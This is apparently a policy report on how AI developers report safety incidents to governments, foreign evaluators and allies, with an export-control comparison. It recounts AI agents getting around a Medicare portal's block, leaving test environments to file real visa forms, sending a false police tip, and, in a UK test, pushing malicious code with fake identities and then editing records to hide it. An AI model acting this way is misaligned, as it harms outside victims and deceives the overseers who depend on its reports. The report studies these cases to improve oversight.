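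Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* contradicts this, saying on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. EFE's quotation from Regnier does not specify which incident OpenAI reported, so the spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face breach. The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents targeted in May. OpenAI says that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm claims that they tried to exploit a security flaw.

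### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after the portal blocked its access to some information. It reached public and non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

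The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to find the breach and any time it then took to tell the Australian government. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the activity in a review started after the Hugging Face incident. If that review began around 20 July, the first 32 days passed before OpenAI started looking, which leaves at most 52 days for the search and the notice. A reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have affected only any time between discovery and notice.

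Australia did not detect the breach either. The portal had correctly blocked the agent, but apparently nobody noticed that the agent then found a way around the block. Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Another two weeks passed between OpenAI's notice and the public announcement, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays within the government. A reporting deadline for developers does not shorten delays that occur after the government receives the report.

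OpenAI's review found that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Because the harm was small, the breach would not have been reportable in California, or in New York had its law been in force. It may not have been serious enough to report under the EU's Code either, and any such report would have gone to Brussels.

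Australia was a victim here and did not regulate OpenAI. Its staff needed to know quickly which files the agent had touched and whether the agent had left anything behind, so they could secure the system. A regulator is more interested in why the agent ignored a refusal and whether the developer has fixed the cause. The short incident report that California requires would not have given Australia what it needed, even if OpenAI had sent a copy.

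### Visa forms and a false police tip

Two of Anthropic's incidents affected American public bodies without any hacking. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

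Ordinary cybersecurity rules are of little use here, because a website that accepts a form from the public is working as intended. The federal definition of a control incident fits better, since the model left the practice environment its operator had set, but that definition dates from October, after the last application. If Anthropic had noticed the May applications in May, it could presumably have prevented the ones in August.

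In the second incident, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Parnes reports that it went undetected for 72 days, so it was discovered around 28 September, shortly before the police heard in early October. The table shows when a report would have been due, counting from different starting dates, if the incident had qualified for one.

| Start of the clock | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
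|---|---|---|
| The model sends the tip, 18 July | 21 July | 2 August |
| Anthropic finds it, about 28 September | About 1 October | About 13 October |

Counting from discovery, Anthropic either met the 72-hour deadline or missed it by a few days, and it easily met the 15-day deadline. The report was prompt by that measure, but the police had already been holding a false tip for more than ten weeks. If the clock had started on 18 July, both deadlines would have passed before Anthropic knew of the tip, so requiring better monitoring directly would make more sense.

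The false tip almost certainly did not qualify as a critical safety incident under California law anyway, because it injured nobody. If officers had acted on it and hurt someone, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control.

Better monitoring seems possible. OpenAI found that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already had similar monitors but had not run them on that test. Searching old records also works, but only partly. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. It disclosed these on 30 July, but the Philadelphia tip, by then 12 days old, stayed hidden for another two months.

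Evidence can also disappear when detection is slow. Parnes notes that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. Philadelphia learned of the tip within that period, and Australia had six days of it left when OpenAI's notice arrived. A victim that learns of an incident after four months may have no records of its own to compare with the developer's account.

### Google's four months

In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news article on bzh.life, reports that this happened during a cybersecurity test. According to Parnes, Google took roughly four months to confirm the incident. Much less is public about this case than about the others, including when the three companies learned of it and whether Google told any government.

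A company may suspect in June that its model reached a real system but not confirm it until September, after its engineers have matched the logs. New York's reasonable-belief trigger could then start the reporting clock three months earlier than a formal determination would. The public dates do not show whether Google was unaware of the problem during the four months or was investigating it. A regulator would need to know which before calling the delay unreasonable.

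### When the victim is in another country

American and European rules mostly do not require a developer to tell the government of the country where the harm occurs. The Medicare case raises this issue, which lawmakers seem not to have had in mind.

In California, New York and the EU, who receives an incident report depends on who regulates the developer or the model, usually regardless of where the victim is. The main exception is Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires reports to go to the country where the incident occurred, but only for high-risk systems and only within the EU. Article 55 also mentions national authorities "where appropriate", which might have included German authorities in the wiki incident but would not have included Australian ones.

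Suppose the water utility in the example were in Ontario and the attack injured someone. A Californian developer would have to report to California, to New York from 2027, and probably to the EU if it had placed the model on the EU market, but none of their laws would require it to tell the Canadian government.

The US Key Practices come closer to filling the gap, because they recommend that developers notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised. OpenAI was already doing something similar in July, when it updated its first public statement on the Hugging Face breach and promised to keep notifying the owners of other services whose accounts its models had used (OpenAI, 2026). This protects a foreign government when it owns the system, as Australia did. If the agent had entered a private hospital in Melbourne, the notice would have gone to the hospital, and the Australian government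 would have learned of the breach only if the hospital passed it on.

Notifying the owner is still the right first step, since the owner can change passwords and check its logs. But an owner knows only about its own case, while a government told of several incidents could warn other hospitals or ask the developer to keep its agents off a type of system they had repeatedly broken into.

According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, and that the company is working with dozens of government agencies around the world. Those contacts may work well for governments that a developer already deals with. A smaller country with no AI regulator and no relationship with the company has more reason to want a formal duty to disclose, but it has the least power to impose one on a developer based in California.

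## Findings shared with foreign evaluators and allied governments

Governments sometimes learn of safety findings by testing models themselves or from an ally, rather than from a developer's report. In the second half of 2026, findings passed between Britain and the United States in two cases, once in each direction. In the first, a British institute caught an American model attacking a real software project. In the second, the US government told Britain about encryption weaknesses that AI companies had found.

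### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents through a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks 122 times, using seven models. One was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

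AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but judged that several attempts had only narrowly failed.

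The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, and AISI's security team discovered it on 28 July, when general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, the American company that hosts the software project, and contacted other affected parties. AISI does not say when it told Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic was still looking forward to learning more from AISI on the day of publication, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so it probably depended on AISI for the details.

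The explanation took much longer. In its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it frequently described such an attack as harmful when researchers asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic's October assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

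The October result is arguably more useful than the August one to a government deciding how far to trust such agents, because it suggests that a plain warning in the instructions would not have prevented the attack. A report due within 72 hours or 15 days would have contained only the basic facts of the event.

### Whether Anthropic had to tell a government

None of the main reporting rules clearly required Anthropic to report what its model did in the British test.

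| Rule | Why it probably did not require a report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody was injured, and the model deceived strangers, not its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | The duty starts in 2027, and the definition has the same limits |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None of the four listed harms occurred |
| US Key Practices | The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies published it in October |

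SB 53's deception category came closest to covering the episode, but it covers only models that deceive their own developer, and the Mythos 5 agent ran on AISI's systems. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Even if it had also falsified AISI's logs, the category would apparently not apply, though a model that fools a government evaluator is at least as worrying as one that fools its developer. The summaries that large developers send to California would not cover the episode either, because they cover risks from a developer's own internal use.

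The event looks like a near miss under the EU Code of Practice, so Anthropic might have had to update its Model Report if it had placed Mythos 5 on the EU market.

The event fits the American definition of a control incident well. But the operator was AISI, a British agency, so the Key Practices would have applied most naturally to it. AISI had already done much of what they recommend by notifying GitHub and the others. Britain does not appear to have a reporting law like SB 53, and AISI is not a regulator, so any firm duty between AISI and Anthropic would have had to come from their agreement.

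### What is public about access agreements

AISI relies on developers to give it access, and the detailed terms of that access do not appear to be public. It describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off developers' filters. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before the model's release, as part of what it calls an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic.

OpenAI's published memorandum of understanding with the British government, signed in July 2025, provides for sharing technical information with AISI but is not legally binding. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave its AI institute access to major models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with AISI on feedback to the companies, so the developers knew from the start that the two governments might share findings. The announcement set no deadline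 for passing on an urgent finding.

AISI said in an early description of its methods, also from 2024, that it would publish selected results but withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. That leaves a lot to its judgement. In the Mythos 5 case, the agreements evidently did not stop it from naming both developers and publishing within a week.

It is less clear what AISI may tell the rest of the British government or an ally. A developer that gives a model to a foreign institute should probably assume that ministers and security officials in that country can learn of a serious finding, perhaps before its own government does. If it wants both governments to know at the same time, it would have to tell its own government itself, since no American law clearly requires AISI or the developer to do so.

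### The lattice papers

In the cryptography case, Anthropic itself found the problem. On 30 November 2026 it published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. These seem hard to solve even for quantum computers, so NIST based two of its new cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on them.

An internal Claude model had found a faster quantum attack on some of these problems. For a fixed number of lattice components, the attack's computing time grows roughly as n raised to the power of log n, where n is the size of each component. This growth is much slower than cryptographers had expected. But the two standards fix n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the attack does not help at the sizes people use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that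 even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Anthropic shared the results with several of its members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the US government also received drafts in advance. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

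The two weeks were useful because the finding was easy to misread. An official who heard only about a fast quantum attack on the mathematics behind two federal standards might have told agencies to stop adopting the standards. That would have been a mistake. CIRG warned that delay would leave people relying on older systems that are much easier for a quantum computer to break. A report made within 72 hours could have included the claim, but probably not the assessment.

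Sharing drafts also had a drawback. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recounts how a speculative article in Nature on 26 November and a cryptic post about the new panel fed several days of rumours. According to The Block, Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an early copy, later asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to reassure the public.

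Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery more quietly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, the company shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and agreed with them on when to publish. The designers most needed to know, and no government had to act because nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems.

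### The unpublished discoveries

The more serious findings, weaknesses in current encryption that US agencies acknowledged on 2 December, remain secret. The agencies did not mean Anthropic's papers, though Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, note that this was unclear at first. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic explained in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

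Nobody outside can check how prompt the reports were, because the companies have not published the dates of their discoveries.

| Finding | Who knew before the public | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | HAWK's designers, from June | The full result, from 28 July |
| Attack on lattice problems | Several cryptographers, from 16 November, and the US government | The full result, from 30 November |
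| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The US government, then Britain's cybersecurity agency, and at least one internet company | Only that the weaknesses exist, from 2 December |

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the centre had learned of the encryption threat from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not identify the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had found the problem to the NSA. An ally that receives a finding this way can use it to protect its own systems but may be unable to explain it to the companies it advises.

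European Union governments seem to have received less. Kurir's *Amerikanci drže Evropsku uniju "u mraku"*, a Serbian summary of reporting by Politico, describes officials who had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected the key facts to reach Europe late. The American internet company Cloudflare had learned more than some of these governments. Its chief executive said it had received a briefing but could not yet give all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

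The case for secrecy is that an attacker who knew which system was weak, and roughly why, could look for the same method of attack. But the people who run computer systems need to know what to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that without this information they will rush expensive upgrades and cause outages. He also points out that the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The NSA has a conflict of interest in these decisions because it protects American secrets and also breaks other people's codes.

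### Whether any law required the companies to report

The companies had discovered a weakness that, in their words, had always existed, and there is no public sign that anyone had used it to cause harm. Wei and Heim would probably call this a hazard rather than an incident. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also labels the July findings a hazard, although an automated system assigned the label.

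California's incident rules therefore did not apply. A large developer might have had to mention the discovery in its next quarterly summary to the state, but only as a risk from its own use of the model, not as a weakness that a foreign intelligence service might also find.

The EU's duty to report incidents also depends on harm, and no Model Report was due because the models were unreleased. The Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning only for flaws that someone is actively exploiting, so it does not apply to an unpublished mathematical result.

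The cooperation may not have been entirely voluntary in practice, though. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Axios has likened the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A company that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model has a strong reason to share findings from its last one with them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, chair of the Super Intelligence Force, instead linked the companies' conduct to their voluntary commitments in the White House Accord.

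Reporting also led the NSA to ask OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work on cryptography except in small teams that coordinated closely with it, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which relays a Financial Times story. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reports that both companies continued testing, possibly in those teams. The request makes sense if the discovery is as sensitive as officials suggest. But a developer that expects reporting to restrict its research has a reason to wait to report until it is very sure of the result.

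The request is also in tension with the review group's advice. CIRG wants AI companies to tell cryptographers which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks are valuable evidence that a system is safe, but no incident rule would require companies to report them.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Sharing findings with an outside evaluator can also be risky for staff. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

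The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the American research organisation that had studied OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach. He considered talking to METR his job. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

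The public evidence does not settle who is right. A developer has good reasons to control what leaves the company, since a test log may contain a working attack or a customer's data. But an evaluator depends on employees to explain what is missing from the official documents, and they will say less if they don't know what they are allowed to share. Whistleblower law offers them little certainty, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

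A written agreement can make clearer what employees may share with an outside evaluator. Anthropic has signed one with METR that allows Anthropic staff to share confidential information with it. Such an agreement would not prevent every dispute, but an employee could cite it if one arose. If the evaluator is foreign, the company must also check whether export law requires a licence to share the technical material.

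### When an evaluator or contractor finds the problem

Who owns a finding depends mostly on the contract. Copyright can protect the wording of an evaluator's report but not the facts in it, so the important terms are the ones that decide who may disclose the facts and who keeps the logs. For the Mythos 5 test, AISI had the records and published first. In a separate set of four incidents, Claude models reached the internet because of a mistake in test environments that a partner had built. Anthropic could search the transcripts itself, and its final check used Claude to review 9.2 million of them. A developer without access to the logs would have to rely on the partner's account and might not be able to tell a regulator whether the event had happened before.

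A confidentiality term generally does not excuse a developer from making a report that a statute requires, because two companies cannot cancel a legal duty by private agreement. But the term can delay the report by keeping the developer from learning the facts. For example, an evaluator working for two rival companies might find a safeguard failure in one company's model and realise that the other's has the same weakness, but its contract with the first company may forbid it to warn the second. The EU's Code also accepts some delay of this kind through its exception for confidential evaluators' reports.

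Government secrecy is harder to deal with. If AISI gave a developer a classified finding about an incident the developer had to report in California, its staff might break British law by passing the finding on. SB 53's exception for federal contracts does not cover foreign governments' secrecy rules. The developer would probably have to ask AISI for a version it could share, or investigate the incident again from its own records.

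The date of discovery can depend on the evaluator's relationship with the developer. In the water utility example, suppose a contractor was running the agent and the attack injured someone. The contractor finds the cause on 1 June and tells the developer on 10 June. The developer's engineers confirm it on 12 June.

| Start of the clock | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, cyberattack, 5 days | California, 15 days |
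|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor finds the cause, 1 June | 4 June | 6 June | 16 June |
| The developer hears, 10 June | 13 June | 15 June | 25 June |
| The developer confirms, 12 June | 15 June | 17 June | 27 June |

The middle row is the most natural reading of the New York and EU rules, because the contractor's message would normally give the developer a reasonable belief that its model was involved. A regulator might argue that the deadline runs from 1 June. American courts often treat a company as knowing what its representative learns while working for it, and a contractor hired to run safety tests could count as a representative. The New York report would then have been six days late when the developer first heard of the problem. The argument would be much weaker for AISI, which tests models for the British government, not on Anthropic's behalf.

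Developers can reduce this risk by requiring contractors to report serious events within a day and by exempting legally required reports from confidentiality terms. Defence contractors already pass similar duties to their suppliers through flow-down clauses. A foreign government institute may agree to warn a developer quickly, but it is unlikely to accept a term requiring the developer's permission before it tells its own ministers.

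## Export control as a model: licences, disclosures and reports on sharing

US export law governs what a developer may tell a foreign person, whether or not any AI law applies. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover weapons and related technical data.

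Both sets of rules can stop or delay a developer that wants to share a safety finding with a foreign evaluator or government. They also contain several long-running reporting systems, parts of which lawmakers could copy for AI.

### When telling someone counts as an export

Sending a controlled file from California to London is an export, and releasing it to a foreign person in California is a deemed export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, a release can happen through a conversation, an exchange of messages, or letting someone see something that reveals the technology. A developer that shows a test transcript to a foreign colleague on a shared screen may have exported it. Knowingly sharing a password that opens a controlled file can require the same permission as sharing the file.

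The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. A foreign engineer in San Francisco might therefore be free to run a test program but need a licence to read its source code.

The EAR and the ITAR also treat nationality differently. Suppose the engineer was an Iranian citizen and later became a Canadian one. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under the EAR, only the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency matters, so the release is an export to Canada. Under the ITAR, every citizenship the person has ever held counts, so the same release is also an export to Iran.

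Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Commerce Control List names the sensitive items. Anything else under the EAR is labelled "EAR99" and usually needs a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients or uses such as chemical weapons. A lot of AI safety material is probably EAR99.

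### What the controls leave out

Many findings are not subject to the EAR, because the regulations cover information only if it is "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. In the water utility example, a statement that the agent broke into the practice system in seven attempts out of ten would not help anyone build or use anything, so the developer could probably send it anywhere. A step-by-step account of the break-in is much more likely to count as technology.

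The EAR also exclude unclassified technology that its owner has published without restricting further distribution, for example on an open website. Sending a draft to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research also counts as publication if the author intends to make the work public. Anthropic could probably have relied on this exclusion when it shared its lattice papers with cryptographers two weeks early. The exclusion is harder to apply to the encryption weaknesses that remain secret, because explaining them confidentially to a foreign expert would not be a step towards publication.

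Fundamental research is a separate exclusion. It covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A company can use this exclusion under the EAR, but loses it for any part of the results it decides to keep confidential. Developers often split tests for dangerous capabilities this way, publishing the score in the system card and keeping the method confidential.

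The ITAR are stricter. Their exclusion for fundamental research applies only to accredited American universities, so a company's laboratory cannot use it.

Because of these exclusions, a developer can publish a full account of an attack without a licence under the EAR, but may need one to send the same account in confidence to a single foreign expert. This is awkward for safety work, because confidential sharing is usually the more responsible choice when a finding is dangerous.

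### One test report and three recipients

Suppose the developer in the water utility example writes a report on its March finding. It contains a summary of the results, a description of how the agent found and used a flaw in the pump-control software, and the source code of the test program. The developer wants to send the report to a French engineer in its San Francisco office, a security contractor in Poland and AISI in London.

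The summary can probably go to all three, because it isn't technology. But the description of the attack may be technology for developing "intrusion software", which the control list defines as software that evades or defeats a computer's defences in order to take or change data, or run an outsider's commands. Exporting such technology to any country except Canada requires a licence, unless an exception or exemption applies. The test program could fall under a related entry if it is specially designed to launch or direct such attacks, but an ordinary program for scoring a model would not.

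| Recipient | What the law sees | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| French engineer in San Francisco, on a work visa | A deemed export to France | The engineer's latest citizenship or permanent residency |
| Contractor in Poland | An export to Poland | Whether the firm is on a restricted list, what it will do with the material, and the nationality of staff who will see it |
| AISI in London | An export to the British government | Whether the exception for cybersecurity items covers that government |

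The developer could probably send the attack description to all three without a licence, because the EAR's exception for cybersecurity items covers most recipients in friendly countries. If the contractor or the institute were Chinese, the exception would probably not apply, and the developer would need to get a licence first. A licence for a Chinese government institute seems very unlikely.

The answer would be different if the developer had adapted the model for a weapon and the report described how it failed in combat. That description would probably be technical data under the ITAR, so even the French engineer would need State Department approval or a specific exemption to see it. Approved organisations in Britain and Australia have had a broad exemption since 2024, but a developer could not assume that every evaluator was approved.

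The law is less clear on access to the model itself. If AISI sends requests to a model over the internet, it receives the answers but never holds the weights. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the bureau that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. By analogy, letting AISI use a model would not be an export, though the model's answers might contain controlled technology. The Commerce Department took a different view in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that position novel.

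A developer that is unsure can ask the bureau to classify an item or give an advisory opinion. The regulations allow 14 days for a classification and 30 for an opinion, and a licence can take much longer. These periods are too long for some incident reports. The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer five days to report a serious cyberattack to the AI Office in Brussels, and sending a technical account there from California is an export. To meet both sets of rules, a developer needs to work out in advance which kinds of detail it may send.

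### The exemption for vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have already had this argument with export officials, over controls meant to keep hacking tools from repressive governments. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to add systems that create, deliver or direct intrusion software to their control lists, along with the technology for developing such software. They did not add the intrusion software itself.

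The bureau proposed American rules in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. The rules posed a problem because researchers often have to explain how to exploit a flaw when they report it to the company that must fix it. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences to continue its ordinary exchanges about flaws. A researcher might have had to wait weeks for a licence to warn a foreign software maker about a flaw while criminals exploited it.

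The bureau withdrew its plan, and American negotiators reopened talks with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The United States added these exemptions to its own rules in 2021, and they took effect in March 2022.

Both terms depend on who receives the information and why. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. In the example, the developer could explain the March break-in to a German company that makes the pump-control software, because that company has to repair it. The exemption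 would also apply if the maker were in China, although other American controls might treat the two countries differently.

The exemption covers technology but not the controlled software and equipment, so the developer might still need an exception or a licence to send its test program along with the explanation. The exemption also fits AI evaluators imperfectly, since AISI might want the March report to learn what the model can do rather than to repair a pump. It is unclear whether the drafters meant "vulnerability" to include a set of reworded requests that gets past a model's training, like the one in April.

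The 2015 dispute is the best evidence that a control on sharing can block safety work even when nobody intends it to. Encouragingly, the researchers won, but winning took more than four years from Wassenaar's first decision, and another four years passed before the American exemption took effect.

### Four reporting devices

Under American export law, the government gets information from companies in four main ways, which differ in what prompts the report and how much choice the company has.

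| Device | What prompts it | Timing | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-disclosure (EAR 764.5, ITAR 127.12) | The company's own possible violation | Prompt first notice, then a full account within 180 days (EAR) or 60 days (ITAR) | No |
| Embargoed-country notice (ITAR 126.1(e)(2)) | A proposed or actual transfer of military items or data to a listed country | Immediately | Yes |
| Encryption notices (EAR 740.17, 742.15) | Export or publication of certain encryption products and code | Before export or at publication, yearly or half-yearly, depending on the product | Yes, as a condition of exporting without a licence or publishing the code free of the EAR |
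| Nuclear assistance report (10 CFR 810.12) | The start of permitted nuclear assistance to a foreign person | Within 30 days | Yes |

#### Self-disclosure of violations

A company that may have broken the EAR generally does not have to report itself, but it has strong reasons to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure* makes disclosure a mitigating factor when officials set a penalty, and makes a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation an aggravating one. BIS added the aggravating factor in September 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024). Disclosure counts as mitigating only if the company makes it before the government has learned of the matter from another source and begun to investigate.

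When a company voluntarily discloses a minor or technical violation, such as citing the wrong licence exception when another would have applied, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts a short account without most of the supporting documents. Companies can combine a quarter's minor violations in one submission, and the bureau aims to resolve them within 60 days. For a significant violation, the company sends a first notice and then investigates. The bureau's 2013 rule, *Time Limit for Completion of Voluntary Self-Disclosures*, gives the company 180 days from the bureau's receipt of that notice to deliver the full account.

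Suppose the developer discovers on 20 April that it sent a controlled attack description to a contractor without the licence it needed. If it notifies the bureau on 22 April, the full account is due by 19 October. If the description were ITAR technical data, the State Department would expect the full disclosure by 21 June and could refuse to treat a late one as voluntary.

The incentives seem to have some effect. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Encourage Self Disclosures* reports the bureau's claim that its policy changes raised disclosures of significant violations by nearly 30% and useful tips from industry by nearly 20%. But export controls on chips grew quickly in those years, so companies may have had more violations to disclose.

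Self-disclosure also depends on companies knowing what the law forbids. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the bureau announced a broad reading of an existing chip control, said this reading had always applied, and told companies in violation to report themselves. A company that had read the control more narrowly could have learned from the announcement that it was in violation.

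California or New York could adopt a similar scheme quite easily. A large developer that broke its own safety framework could report the breach, investigate it for a few months and receive a lower fine. But neither state would learn of the March finding this way, because the developer broke no rule by discovering what its model could do.

#### Notices about embargoed countries

The ITAR impose a much stricter duty. Anyone who "knows or has reason to know" of a proposed or actual transfer of military items, services or data to certain countries must "immediately inform" the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (Department of State, 2014). These countries include China, Iran and North Korea.

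This is the closest of the four to a warning system, for two reasons. It applies to any person, so a contractor or evaluator who hears of a transfer has the same duty as the company responsible. It also covers proposals, so the report can arrive in time to prevent the transfer. A company cannot treat such a report as voluntary, even if it also discloses its own violation under the ITAR's lenient procedure.

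An AI version might require anyone who learned of a plan to send a frontier model's weights to a listed country to immediately tell the government. That report would come much earlier than the ones California and New York require for weight theft. A "reason to know" standard would also make it harder for a company to delay a report by leaving the facts with a team that didn't understand them, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

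#### Encryption notices

Encryption was once under the same controls as munitions. Since the 1990s the government has gradually dropped most of its licence requirements in return for information about who exports what. A company can now export many ordinary encryption products after classifying them itself, and sends the bureau a list by 1 February each year. For more sensitive products, it submits technical details and can usually start exporting 30 days later without waiting for a licence. For some of these, it must also report sales twice a year.

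A developer that publishes source code for non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published, must email the bureau and a coordinator at the NSA, but does not need their approval. The email gives the code's web address or includes a copy. Since 2021, developers have not had to send this email for code that uses standard methods.

The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA, similarly requires companies to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security at least 25 days before certain chip exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Companies must also describe the chips and any computing cluster they will join.

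Advance notice could suit AI model releases. A developer could send the government its test results 30 days before release and go ahead unless officials objected. The period would be familiar from the voluntary early access in the June 2026 executive order. Like that arrangement, the scheme would not cover models that developers use only internally.

#### Reports on nuclear assistance

The Energy Department's rules on nuclear technology require companies to report sharing even when it is lawful. An American company may give many kinds of civil nuclear help to approved countries, such as Britain or Japan, under a standing permission. Within 30 days of starting, it must tell the department who is giving the help, who is receiving it, what the work involves, where it takes place and when it should end. It must also confirm that the recipient has agreed not to pass the technology on without whatever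 approval the rules require. More sensitive work needs individual permission, and the company must then report when the work starts and when it finishes. It must also report a decision not to go ahead.

If an American engineer began advising a British reactor builder on 1 June, a report would be due by 1 July. The department would not have to approve the advice but would know about it. As under the EAR, public information and the results of fundamental research are exempt.

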